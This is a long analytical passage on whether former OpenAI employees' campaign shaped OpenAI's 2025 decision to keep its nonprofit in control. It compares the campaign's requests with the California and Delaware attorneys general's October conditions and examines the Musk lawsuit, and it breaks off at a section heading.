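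California's caution suggests that OpenAI did not trade control for a promise not to object, because Bonta would then have had a result to announce. The board gave up a central part of its plan while both reviews were still open. It may have done so because the officials had made clear that the old plan would not pass, or because the directors had worked that out for themselves and hoped for some goodwill, and the public statements fit either explanation.

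Delaware's October release is the most direct claim of credit by anyone in government. Its phrase "engagement and prompting" goes further than Taylor's "dialogue", since prompting implies that the officials raised the matter and OpenAI responded. Jennings had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI has never disputed the claim, even though it would have looked better if it had decided on its own to honor its commitment to its charity.

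Bonta claimed less. In October he cited "extensive negotiations" and concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping OpenAI in California, but he did not say that his office had caused the May reversal. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, credited his state's Department of Justice with "ensuring OpenAI remains a non-profit" after nearly a year of engagement (Delaware Governor's Office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). He also celebrated that OpenAI still called Delaware its corporate home. No one has said that he took part in the negotiations, so his statement adds little to Jennings's.

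Neither attorney general mentioned the former employees, or any other outside group, in these statements, though they had little reason to.

### The campaigners' accounts

The campaigners did not claim credit for the May decision at the time. In its May letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) treated the announcement as incomplete and asked for more detail. When Obsolete told Whitmer that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, he said he was glad, but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had over the existing company. This restraint made tactical sense because the attorneys general had not finished, and declaring victory would have given them a reason to stop.

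LASST later claimed some of the credit, but it had an incentive to show results, and it did not single out the former employees among its allies.

The campaigners were the people most likely to publicize any sign that the letter had worked, such as a call from a state lawyer about the Hershey precedent or a reply from a director. When asked in November 2025 about his contact with the officials, Whitmer cited only the appearance of one word in a government document. His silence on anything more is better evidence against the letter's influence than the officials' silence, because he had less reason to keep quiet. It is not conclusive, since a campaigner might well keep conversations with a state lawyer confidential to preserve the lawyer's trust.

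### OpenAI's letter to Bonta

Ten days after the announcement, two of OpenAI's outside lawyers sent Bonta a thirteen-page reply to the nonprofit coalition's April petition. Obsolete obtained the letter and was the first to report it. One signatory, William Savitt, was also defending OpenAI against Musk. The letter uses Musk's name nearly twenty times, by Obsolete's count, and reads partly as an argument in that case.

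OpenAI's lawyers explained the May decision much as Taylor and Altman had, as the result of "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with the two offices. Their account of the talks with the offices carries more weight because Bonta was its reader, and his staff had taken part in those talks and could have recognized a false description. Bonta had no easy way to verify the consultation with civic leaders.

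OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan by describing how the nonprofit would control the PBC. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. Obsolete noted that the removal power matched a recommendation in the campaign's follow-up letter. But OpenAI probably did not get it from the campaign. The campaign dated its letter 12 May, only three days before OpenAI's, and the lawyers listed the power among matters on which the board had already "settled". The power to dismiss directors is also a large part of what controlling a company normally involves.

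The lawyers also conceded in the letter that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which was the campaign's main objection. They said that the nonprofit would have "access to" the PBC's technology, from which Obsolete inferred that the nonprofit would no longer own the technology. They also acknowledged that many investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

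Obsolete first reported that OpenAI's statement contradicted an earlier Bloomberg story that described the company's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. A reader objected that a round can attract more money than the company wants even if some investors stay away. Obsolete agreed that "contradicted" was too strong, but maintained that the statement cast doubt on the Bloomberg report. The reader's other point is more useful here. OpenAI had raised the money only by promising to restructure, so it could not simply wait for the attorneys general to lose interest.

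The letter is unreliable on the reversal itself. The lawyers told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work, and that the coalition wanted him to block a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". But that restructuring was OpenAI's published plan when the coalition wrote on 9 April, as Obsolete pointed out. The lawyers implied as much themselves when they said the board had decided the matter in May. They were trying to show that the coalition had misunderstood OpenAI, and an account of how OpenAI had changed its plan under pressure would have undermined that argument.

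They wrote that some of the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Around the same time, OpenAI's representatives emailed coalition members to propose "a different kind of partnership". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, sent both documents to Obsolete and complained that the company was implying that his members worked with Musk. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had taken no money from Musk or any other OpenAI competitor.

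The lawyers quoted the former employees' court brief, which they described as "supporting Musk's pending litigation", but did not otherwise mention former employees or the April letter. They were answering a different group's petition, so they had no particular need to.

They also assured Bonta that the plan was "the product of careful consideration by the Board". An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that the board was "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists" and that calling it a check on Altman was "a joke". The source was plainly hostile and offered no evidence about the May decision. If the description is fair, what Altman thought the two states would accept matters more than what the directors read in April.

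### Who the "civic leaders" were

OpenAI does not seem to have counted former employees as "civic leaders", although in ordinary English the phrase might cover one who runs a public campaign. In the 15 May letter, its lawyers called the coalition's members "the civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition", but referred to the former employees as "former OpenAI employees" and associated them with Musk.

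Another possible source of the advice was a commission OpenAI had set up to guide the nonprofit's charitable work. On 15 April OpenAI named the commission's advisers, including Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, former head of a large California health foundation. The commission then asked many community organizations for their views, including every group in the coalition. Before the reversal, an OpenAI spokesman had answered critics by saying the company looked forward to advice from leaders with experience in "community-based organizations", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

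In his letter of 5 May, Altman referred to "our newly appointed nonprofit commissioners" separately from the civic leaders, as people with whom OpenAI would work out the details. The civic leaders may therefore have been other people, perhaps the heads of charities who had met the company or signed the petition.

The April letter's signatories could partly fit the phrase. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) describes them as experts, "representatives of nonprofit organizations" and former OpenAI employees. An OpenAI director who counted the letter as hearing from civic leaders would most likely have had the nonprofit representatives in mind. It seems more likely than not that Taylor and Altman meant leaders of charities and community groups. Their wording is vague enough for almost any critic to feel included, which may be why they chose it, and it is very little evidence that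 the former employees in particular had influence.

### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Altman and Taylor testified under oath, a year after the decision, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had largely ruled out the board's reasons for the decision as a subject before the trial.

Musk had asked the judge to exclude evidence of what the attorneys general decided. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the restructuring had involved "conversations and negotiations" with the two offices, but not to describe the specifics or the outcome. It also excluded the California memorandum and the Delaware statement. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so the jury would otherwise have heard OpenAI's side of a private negotiation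 with no way to test it by cross-examination.

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge that how OpenAI reached its current structure, and the attorneys general's role in it, had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". OpenAI quoted that statement against Musk in April, when he changed course and asked the court to unwind the recapitalization. In the same filing, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "substantial negotiations with both Attorneys General" had preceded the deal and produced changes, including provisions to confirm the nonprofit's control. This account is consistent with what the company said in 2025.

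Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, describes questions about Altman's honesty and about Musk's early wish to control the company, but reports no explanation of why the board kept the nonprofit in charge. DW reports that Taylor testified the same day that OpenAI had received a formal takeover offer from a consortium led by Musk's AI company.

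The order did not stop witnesses from saying that former employees had influenced the board directly, but neither side had much reason to ask. OpenAI would not have wanted to draw attention to its critics' success, and Molo had told the judge that he would not go into much detail about the 2025 transaction. The lack of testimony about the April letter is therefore almost no evidence of whether the letter mattered, because the testimony would probably have been the same either way.

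The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, after OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. An appeals court normally works from the trial record, and Gonzalez Rogers had excluded the details of the negotiations from it.

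## The October 2025 conditions compared with the former employees' requests

The talks between OpenAI and the two attorneys general remain mostly private, but the terms they agreed on are public and offer the best test of whether former employees supplied the content of particular conditions. Many of the conditions resemble the campaign's requests, but the officials could easily have taken most, if not all, of them from OpenAI's own documents.

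### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI created a class of stock, Class N, for the nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change, including altering the mission, selling the company or its material assets, and issuing most other stock that carries a vote on directors. These rights last only while the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up.

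The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This gap is small for now, because if the nonprofit voted its 26 percent against a removal, the removal would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74). The gap would widen if OpenAI issued more stock and the nonprofit's share fell.

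The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule bars the PBC's directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" further, so the rule's scope depends largely on how OpenAI interprets the phrase. The campaign regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

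The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's, but he can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one other nonprofit director must be off the PBC's board.

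The conditions also require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they do not work for OpenAI and, in the PBC board's own judgment, have no relationship that could compromise them. Directors who serve on both the PBC and nonprofit boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

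The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter and, at least once a year, a report on its progress toward the mission. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available four times a year. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its own Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review any such transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

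### Where the two texts differ

Jennings obtained nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for almost every California commitment. The exceptions are that Bonta's memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, requires notice before OpenAI moves them out of the state, and has a paragraph about the charitable assets that the nonprofit holds there.

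The documents differ more in legal form. Bonta's is an agreement with OpenAI, whose deputy general counsel signed it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Jennings issued a statement of her own position, and required OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it.

The two attorneys general also seem to treat the Charter slightly differently. Bonta's memorandum obliges the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the commitments describes the PBC as "using the principles", which is closer to a promise to follow them.

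The two texts overlap so closely that the offices almost certainly negotiated jointly. It is therefore hard to tell from the documents which office wanted a particular term. It also means that outsiders needed to persuade only one office to get a suggestion into both texts.

### The requests one by one

The table below lists what Not For Private Gain (2025) asked for in its April letter and May follow-up. It omits the May request for a substitute enforcement system in the PBC's certificate because the campaign offered that only as a fallback.

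The fourth column is a minimum because most letters to the two offices stay private. It includes Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It also includes a Tech Policy Press commentary, *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, which called on the officials to maintain the "primacy and enforceability" of the mission. That wording is close enough to the campaign's that the commentary may not be an independent source. "August letter" means the open letter to OpenAI of 4 August, which raised these points as questions.

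| Request | Letter | Earlier practice | Who else raised it | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, using thirteen questions | April | Both states were already investigating | Public Citizen; coalition of California nonprofits | Both offices reviewed the deal; any use of the questions is not public |
| Keep the nonprofit in control, with at least its existing powers | April, May | The nonprofit managed the business directly | Jennings, by her own account | Partly: it appoints and can remove directors but no longer manages |
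| Give leaders a legal duty to the mission | April, May | The operating agreement set one | Jennings; Tech Policy Press; August letter | Partly: PBC directors have a mission-only duty on safety and security |
| Put profit and winning the AGI race second | April, May | The operating agreement put profit second | Jennings; Tech Policy Press | Partly: on safety and security |
| Let attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest enforce the duty | April | Attorneys general could, through the nonprofit | Tech Policy Press, in general terms | Partly: attorneys general only |
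| Keep the profit caps | April | In place since 2019 | August letter | Not adopted |
| Keep the promise to stop competing and assist | April | In the Charter since 2018 | August letter | Partly: the PBC publishes the Charter as its principles |
| Leave AGI with the nonprofit | April | Altman described this to Congress in 2023 | None known | Not adopted |
| Remove directors who undermined the board's decision | April | None | None known | Not adopted |
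| Keep most directors free of personal interests | April | Only a minority could hold a stake | August letter | Partly: the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| Require relevant expertise on the board | April | No published rule | None known | Not adopted |
| Give the board staff and a budget | April | No published rule | None known | Partly: the PBC supplies staff and services |
| Keep the board informed | April | Directors governed the business themselves | None known | Partly: the committee's chair receives what PBC directors receive |
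| Supervise the reform of the board | April | None | None known | Partly: regular meetings and notice of changes |
| Let the nonprofit fire the PBC's directors and executives | May | The nonprofit ran the company as its manager | OpenAI had settled on removal of directors by 15 May | Partly: directors only |
| Protect the nonprofit's powers from amendment or dilution | May | Operating agreement never published in full | OpenAI had offered a veto over a sale or a new mission | Met, while the nonprofit holds Class N stock |

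Besides asking for an investigation, the campaign made fifteen requests about the terms of the deal. The officials met one, partly met ten and did not adopt four. Bargaining with the campaign's list as an opening position would produce roughly this result, but the officials could have reached much the same one by bargaining from OpenAI's existing documents, without reading either letter.

### Counting the six safeguards

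A simpler measure is how many of the April letter's six safeguards survived. Not For Private Gain did not publish a score in November 2025, but its verdicts amount to two kept, two partly kept and two lost. Its members had a stake in the outcome, which could have biased them in either direction. Favorable verdicts would have pleased their supporters, and unfavorable ones would have given the attorneys general a reason to stay watchful. They called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but also "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

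Scoring the safeguards from the official terms changes one verdict.

| Safeguard | Campaign's verdict | Verdict from the official terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Partly | Partly: on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce a duty to the mission | Partly | Partly: through the nonprofit and the conditions |
| Profit caps | Lost | Lost |
| Majority of the board is independent | Kept | Kept, on the PBC board's own assessment |
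| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | Lost |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Kept | Partly: the PBC publishes the Charter |

The campaign's verdict on the Charter seems too generous. Bonta's memorandum doesn't mention the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. It identifies the Charter by a URL on OpenAI's website, and it doesn't expressly require the nonprofit's approval or notice to Bonta for changes to the Charter. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which doesn't include it.

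The October conditions barely preserve the independence safeguard. In April the campaign had asked for a majority of directors to have no direct or indirect personal interest in the business, a stricter standard than the one OpenAI accepted. The campaign worried that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent even though their other companies had dealings with OpenAI.

The memorandum contains nothing about the two lost safeguards, which concerned capping profits and who would own AGI. The nonprofit can use the PBC's research and technology, but this access does not amount to ownership. The nonprofit also lost its exclusive say over when AGI has arrived. OpenAI had previously said that the nonprofit's board would decide this, but a new agreement with Microsoft requires an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI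 may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

If a kept safeguard counts as one and a partly kept one as a half, the campaign's verdicts total 3 out of 6 and the revised verdicts total 2.5. The half points are arbitrary, and the safeguards are not equally important. Of the six, the campaign cared most about an enforceable duty to the mission, and the profit caps might have been worth more money than all the others combined.

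The choice of baseline affects the comparison more than the half point does. Measured against the existing structure, which had all six safeguards, the public lost more than half of what it had. But when the campaign assessed OpenAI's plans in April and again in May, it could not confirm that any of the six would survive. By October, four had survived at least in part, so most of the improvement came after the May letter. One would expect this timing if the letter had helped, but also if the improvement came from five more months of negotiation by two state offices with their own lawyers.

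### What a matching text can show

The unusual phrase "pecuniary interests" appears in both of the campaign's letters and in the mission-only rule, but the rule's wording need not have come from the letters. The phrase also appears in Delaware's public benefit corporation statute, and any lawyer writing an exception to that statute would probably use the same words.

The campaign made fifteen requests about the deal and counted twenty concessions in the final terms. Both lists were long and dealt with how a charity could keep a company faithful to its mission, so some matches were likely even if neither attorney general's office had read the letters.

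A match between a condition and a request is stronger evidence of influence when the request was unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials who drew on the May letter would have put a mission-first clause in the certificate 90 percent of the time, and that officials who had read only the old operating agreement would have done so 60 percent of the time. Finding the clause would then raise the odds that the letter mattered by a factor of 1.5. Now suppose the officials had required OpenAI to remove directors who had undermined the board's decision. If the chance of that was 20 percent with the letter and 1 percent without it, the factor would be 20.

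The attorneys general did not adopt that request, or the one to let parties with a special interest sue. This is only weak evidence that the letters had no influence, because officials who took them seriously might still have found those requests too extreme or too hard to win.

Two partial matches are more interesting because they go beyond restoring a promise OpenAI had published. The campaign had asked for staff and a budget for the board, and OpenAI agreed to supply the nonprofit with staff and services. The campaign had also asked for timely information, and the committee's chair received a right to it.

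However, the new structure explains both fairly well. A nonprofit that no longer manages the business needs a contract to use the company's people and technology, and Jennings listed access to that technology among her own aims. The right to information fills a gap that another condition created. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board and would have received its papers anyway, but the chair did not, so he needed a separate right to them.

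### The mission-only rule

In its May letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI put a mission-first duty in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. In October, the attorneys general required a version of that duty, which on its face closely matches the request.

The final rule is narrower than the duty the campaign proposed. It covers safety and security rather than everything the company did, applies to directors and members of the committee rather than directors and officers, and leaves out the Charter. Within those limits it is stricter, because it forbids directors to consider other interests at all, whereas the campaign wanted those interests to rank below the mission.

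The legal basis also differs. The campaign relied on section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law, while the official texts cite section 141(a), under which a certificate can change the board's usual powers and duties. This suggests that the officials' or OpenAI's lawyers worked out the mechanism themselves, though they could have taken the idea from the campaign and found a better legal basis.

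The rule's most distinctive feature, a special duty that covers only safety and security, appears in neither letter. It might have been a compromise between officials who wanted the mission to come first in every decision and a company that wanted the usual balancing of the mission against other interests. It might also reflect what the officials cared about most. Jennings's office repeatedly referred to OpenAI's "public safety mission", which is a narrower goal than ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

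OpenAI's old operating agreement is an even more obvious source for the general principle. A lawyer converting the company into a PBC would have had to decide what to do with the agreement's mission-first clause. Moving it to the certificate, the new company's equivalent document, was a natural choice. The May letter could still have helped by explaining why the power to fire directors would not be enough, though the outside lawyers Jennings had hired were capable of spotting that problem themselves.

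The rule is modest evidence that the campaign influenced the terms. The officials' own stated priorities explain the safety part of the proposal well, so the evidence would be stronger if they had also adopted the part that went beyond safety.

### A committee older than the campaign

The power to halt a release, probably the most striking condition, is poor evidence that former employees wrote any of the terms. Neither letter mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum gives the committee the powers set out in a unanimous written consent of the nonprofit's board, a resolution that all the directors sign without meeting. The board adopted that consent on 15 September 2024, seven months before the April letter and more than three weeks before Jennings opened her review.

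The next day, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter. It would review safety evaluations for major releases and, "along with the full board", have the authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for an international AI summit in Paris, described the same authority two months before the April letter.

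The officials presented the committee's powers as existing ones, which fits this history. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and its approval right must be "consistent with current practice". Although the committee already had much of this power, the campaign could call the approval right "the most important change from OpenAI's original proposal" because the December plan would have left the nonprofit with no oversight of the business. Keeping the committee was a large improvement on that plan, but not on what OpenAI was already doing.

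How much the officials added is uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the consent. In 2024 OpenAI spoke of delaying a release, whereas the memorandum refers to halting one, including when OpenAI's thresholds would permit the release. That could be a real extension or just a clearer description. The phrase "along with the full board" also leaves unclear whether the committee could act alone in 2024, whereas the memorandum gives the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board.

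Some of the protections around the committee seem to be new. OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The PBC must agree by contract to the committee's approval right, which was unnecessary while the nonprofit managed the business itself. Jennings's office specified that the committee would "not be moved to the PBC", which suggests that someone had considered moving it or that the officials feared OpenAI might. The chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, so at least one committee member does not also owe a duty to stockholders.

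These additions serve the April letter's general aim of a board willing and able to resist management. The campaign had proposed other ways to achieve this, such as removing directors and requiring expertise, but the officials chose to protect a body that OpenAI had already set up.

### Did the 2024 departures create the committee?

Former employees may also have affected this condition by leaving. On 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced that they were resigning. They led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Fortune (2024) reported that the latest in a series of departures had raised questions about whether OpenAI was gradually hollowing out its safety team. OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after creating it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as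 it starts training new model* (2024).

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, two weeks after the resignations. That day, Fortune (2024) linked the committee to the end of the Superalignment team, as other news outlets did. OpenAI had just lost its best-known safety researchers, so it had an obvious reason to show that it still took safety seriously.

OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason, which was that it had recently begun training its next frontier model and expected it to be a step toward AGI. Both explanations could be true. The start of a major training run is a sensible time to review safety procedures. OpenAI also welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment", which sounds like a reference to the criticism, though it did not mention the resignations.

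The original committee was also much weaker than the one in the memorandum. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders were also members. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. In September, after that review, the committee gained the authority to delay releases and Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter had joined only in August, when OpenAI appointed him to its board for his expertise in AI safety (OpenAI, 2024).

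The departures probably helped bring about the May committee, and the main evidence is how close together the two events were. They are a weaker explanation for the September powers, since four months had passed and the committee itself had recommended the changes. OpenAI was also preparing to restructure by then, and a more independent committee might have made that easier to defend. There is no direct evidence for either motive.

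Even if the departures caused all of it, that would not be the kind of influence the campaign sought. Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed the April letter. Seven of the ten former employees who signed it left OpenAI in 2024, judging by the dates beside their names, so some of them may have added to the company's embarrassment that year. But they would have influenced the committee by making OpenAI worry about its reputation, months before anyone wrote to the attorneys general about the December plan.

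### Teenagers, headquarters and price

Some conditions can be traced much more clearly, to the attorneys general's own concerns rather than the campaign. For example, OpenAI promised to keep taking measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others". Neither letter had asked for anything about children, but the attorneys general had been pressing the company on this subject.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. On 5 September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). They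 called the recent deaths "unacceptable".

The two officials connected these concerns to the restructuring. They reminded the board that the recapitalization plan "is subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). They also wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it (quoted in WHYY, *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). Bonta's memorandum followed 52 days later.

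Besides producing the condition about teenagers, the September letter probably influenced the mission-only rule. In it, both officials treated safety as a legal obligation that came from the charity's mission, which is the idea behind that rule. The campaign had made a broader version of that argument in the spring and may have helped them see it that way. But by September there was also a lawsuit over a boy's death, which would have given them a powerful reason to focus on safety even without the campaign.

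The condition about teenagers is weak given how serious its cause was. Bonta could hardly have left the subject out after that letter, but the memorandum only requires OpenAI to "continue" taking measures, without specifying which ones or how well they must work.

The headquarters condition plainly came from Bonta. Neither of the campaign's letters asked for it, and Jennings had no reason to want it. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's value to California, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), in its summary of Bonta's announcement, lists staying in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The promise to stay is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission.

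Bonta also agreed not to object, on the understanding that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Investment bankers use this language in formal opinions on a price. Jennings had hired Moelis to assess the transaction, and she listed fair financial treatment among her aims. The coalition of California nonprofits had also pressed for full value. The campaign, by contrast, had argued that no price would be enough.

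Jennings's choice of advisers also bears on whether former employees shaped the other conditions. Her spokesperson, Mat Marshall, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state does not often intervene in a company's charter, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals' business activities. An office with little experience of AI companies might have welcomed ideas from people who had worked at one. But it had hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, who could draft governance terms without borrowing from an advocacy group.

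### The Charter as the best candidate

The Charter may be better evidence of the campaign's influence than either the mission-only rule or the committee. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter "was important to us" and "one of the key concessions that we got", a remark that Not For Private Gain quoted in November. This is one of the few public comments from either office about how important a particular condition was.

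The word "concession" suggests that OpenAI did not offer the term unprompted, although negotiators often describe whatever they obtain as a concession. In the spring, OpenAI had not said publicly whether the PBC would keep the Charter. In April the campaign asked the officials to preserve the promise to stop competing and assist, and one of its thirteen questions was whether the PBC would recommit to the Charter's principles. In May it wanted directors to owe their primary duty to the Charter as well as to the mission.

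This is also a less obvious thing for a state lawyer to ask for than control of the board or a fair price, because the Charter's most unusual promise concerns a situation that may never arise. Someone who took the risks of an AI race seriously would be more likely to see why the promise mattered. Hedley worked at OpenAI around the time the company wrote the Charter.

The officials could still have thought of including the Charter without him. The old operating agreement named it next to the mission, so a lawyer comparing the old structure with the new one would have noticed if the Charter were missing. The Delaware lawyer did not say where the idea came from. If the campaign did suggest it, the officials adopted only a mild version, since the PBC has to publish the Charter but its directors have no duty to the Charter under the certificate.

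If any condition came from the campaign, it was probably this one. The request was unusual, and no other group is known to have made it earlier. This evidence is suggestive but weak, and it concerns the campaign as a whole rather than its former employees in particular.

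## Musk's lawsuit and takeover bid as an explanation

OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control almost six months before it settled the October terms, so the reversal claim depends on what pressure the board faced in the spring of 2025. The strongest public pressure came from Elon Musk, who was asking a federal court to stop the restructuring and had offered in February to buy the nonprofit's assets. Either move could have persuaded the directors to keep the nonprofit in control, even if no former employee had written to anyone.

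### The promise Musk said he had paid for

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's objections. In August he sued again in federal court, and by November he was making twenty-six claims, including fraud and racketeering. The claim of breach of charitable trust mattered most for the restructuring.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a legal duty to use it that way. In 2025 the court put Musk's gifts to OpenAI at about $44 million, though the figure at trial was $38 million. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman got this money by promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If gifts made on that promise created a trust, moving the business into a company run partly for shareholders might breach it, and a court could forbid the move.

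No contract or gift agreement recorded such a promise, so Musk relied on emails. In 2015 Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI until his co-founders made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

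OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority stake in a for-profit version of the company, along with the job of chief executive. It also alleged that he told his wealth manager to register a Delaware public benefit corporation for it, the same legal form OpenAI adopted eight years later over his objections.

### What the judge said in March 2025

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called Musk's chance of proving that a trust existed "a toss-up", which was not enough to justify a remedy that courts rarely grant.

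The rest of her reasoning was worse for OpenAI. She wrote that if a trust existed and was breached, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to enrich themselves through OpenAI, so she saw nothing unfair in briefly blocking changes to its corporate form. She also agreed with Musk that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when a nonprofit uses the public's money to fund its own conversion. She offered a fall 2025 trial on this claim, and perhaps on the related contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. The full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

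For the purposes of Musk's injunction motion, Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted that he could sue as a donor, but he lacked enough proof of a trust. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that "there might well be a serious flaw" in the plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely went further in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, suggesting that she would have found an injunction justified if Musk had clearly had standing to sue, which misidentifies Musk's obstacle. He could hope to find more proof of a trust in the documents and testimony that a trial would produce, so OpenAI could not count on the problem going away.

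The order may have helped the attorneys general more than it helped Musk. The toss-up was about what a few founders had promised each other in emails. Bonta and Jennings needed those emails less, because they could point to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which states that OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person". They could now also quote a federal judge on the harm an unlawful conversion would do. Neither is known to have done so in talks with OpenAI, but the company's lawyers would have seen the possibility.

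OpenAI did not change its public position after the order, and its lawyers were still defending the December plan in the counterclaims five weeks later. This counts against the idea that the order alone changed the directors' minds, although OpenAI would probably not have announced a change of plan in a filing against Musk.

The trial date also made the lawsuit less urgent. Gonzalez Rogers set the trial for 16 March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Countersuit of Elon Musk Alleges Harassment and ‘Sham’ Takeover Bid*. OpenAI needed to finish reorganizing by the end of 2025 or it could lose as much as $10 billion in funding, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks*. It could therefore have closed the deal before any jury heard the case. A court might still have undone the deal after investors held shares in the new company, but the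 attorneys general were the more immediate obstacle because they could have sued before closing.

### The ruling four days before the announcement

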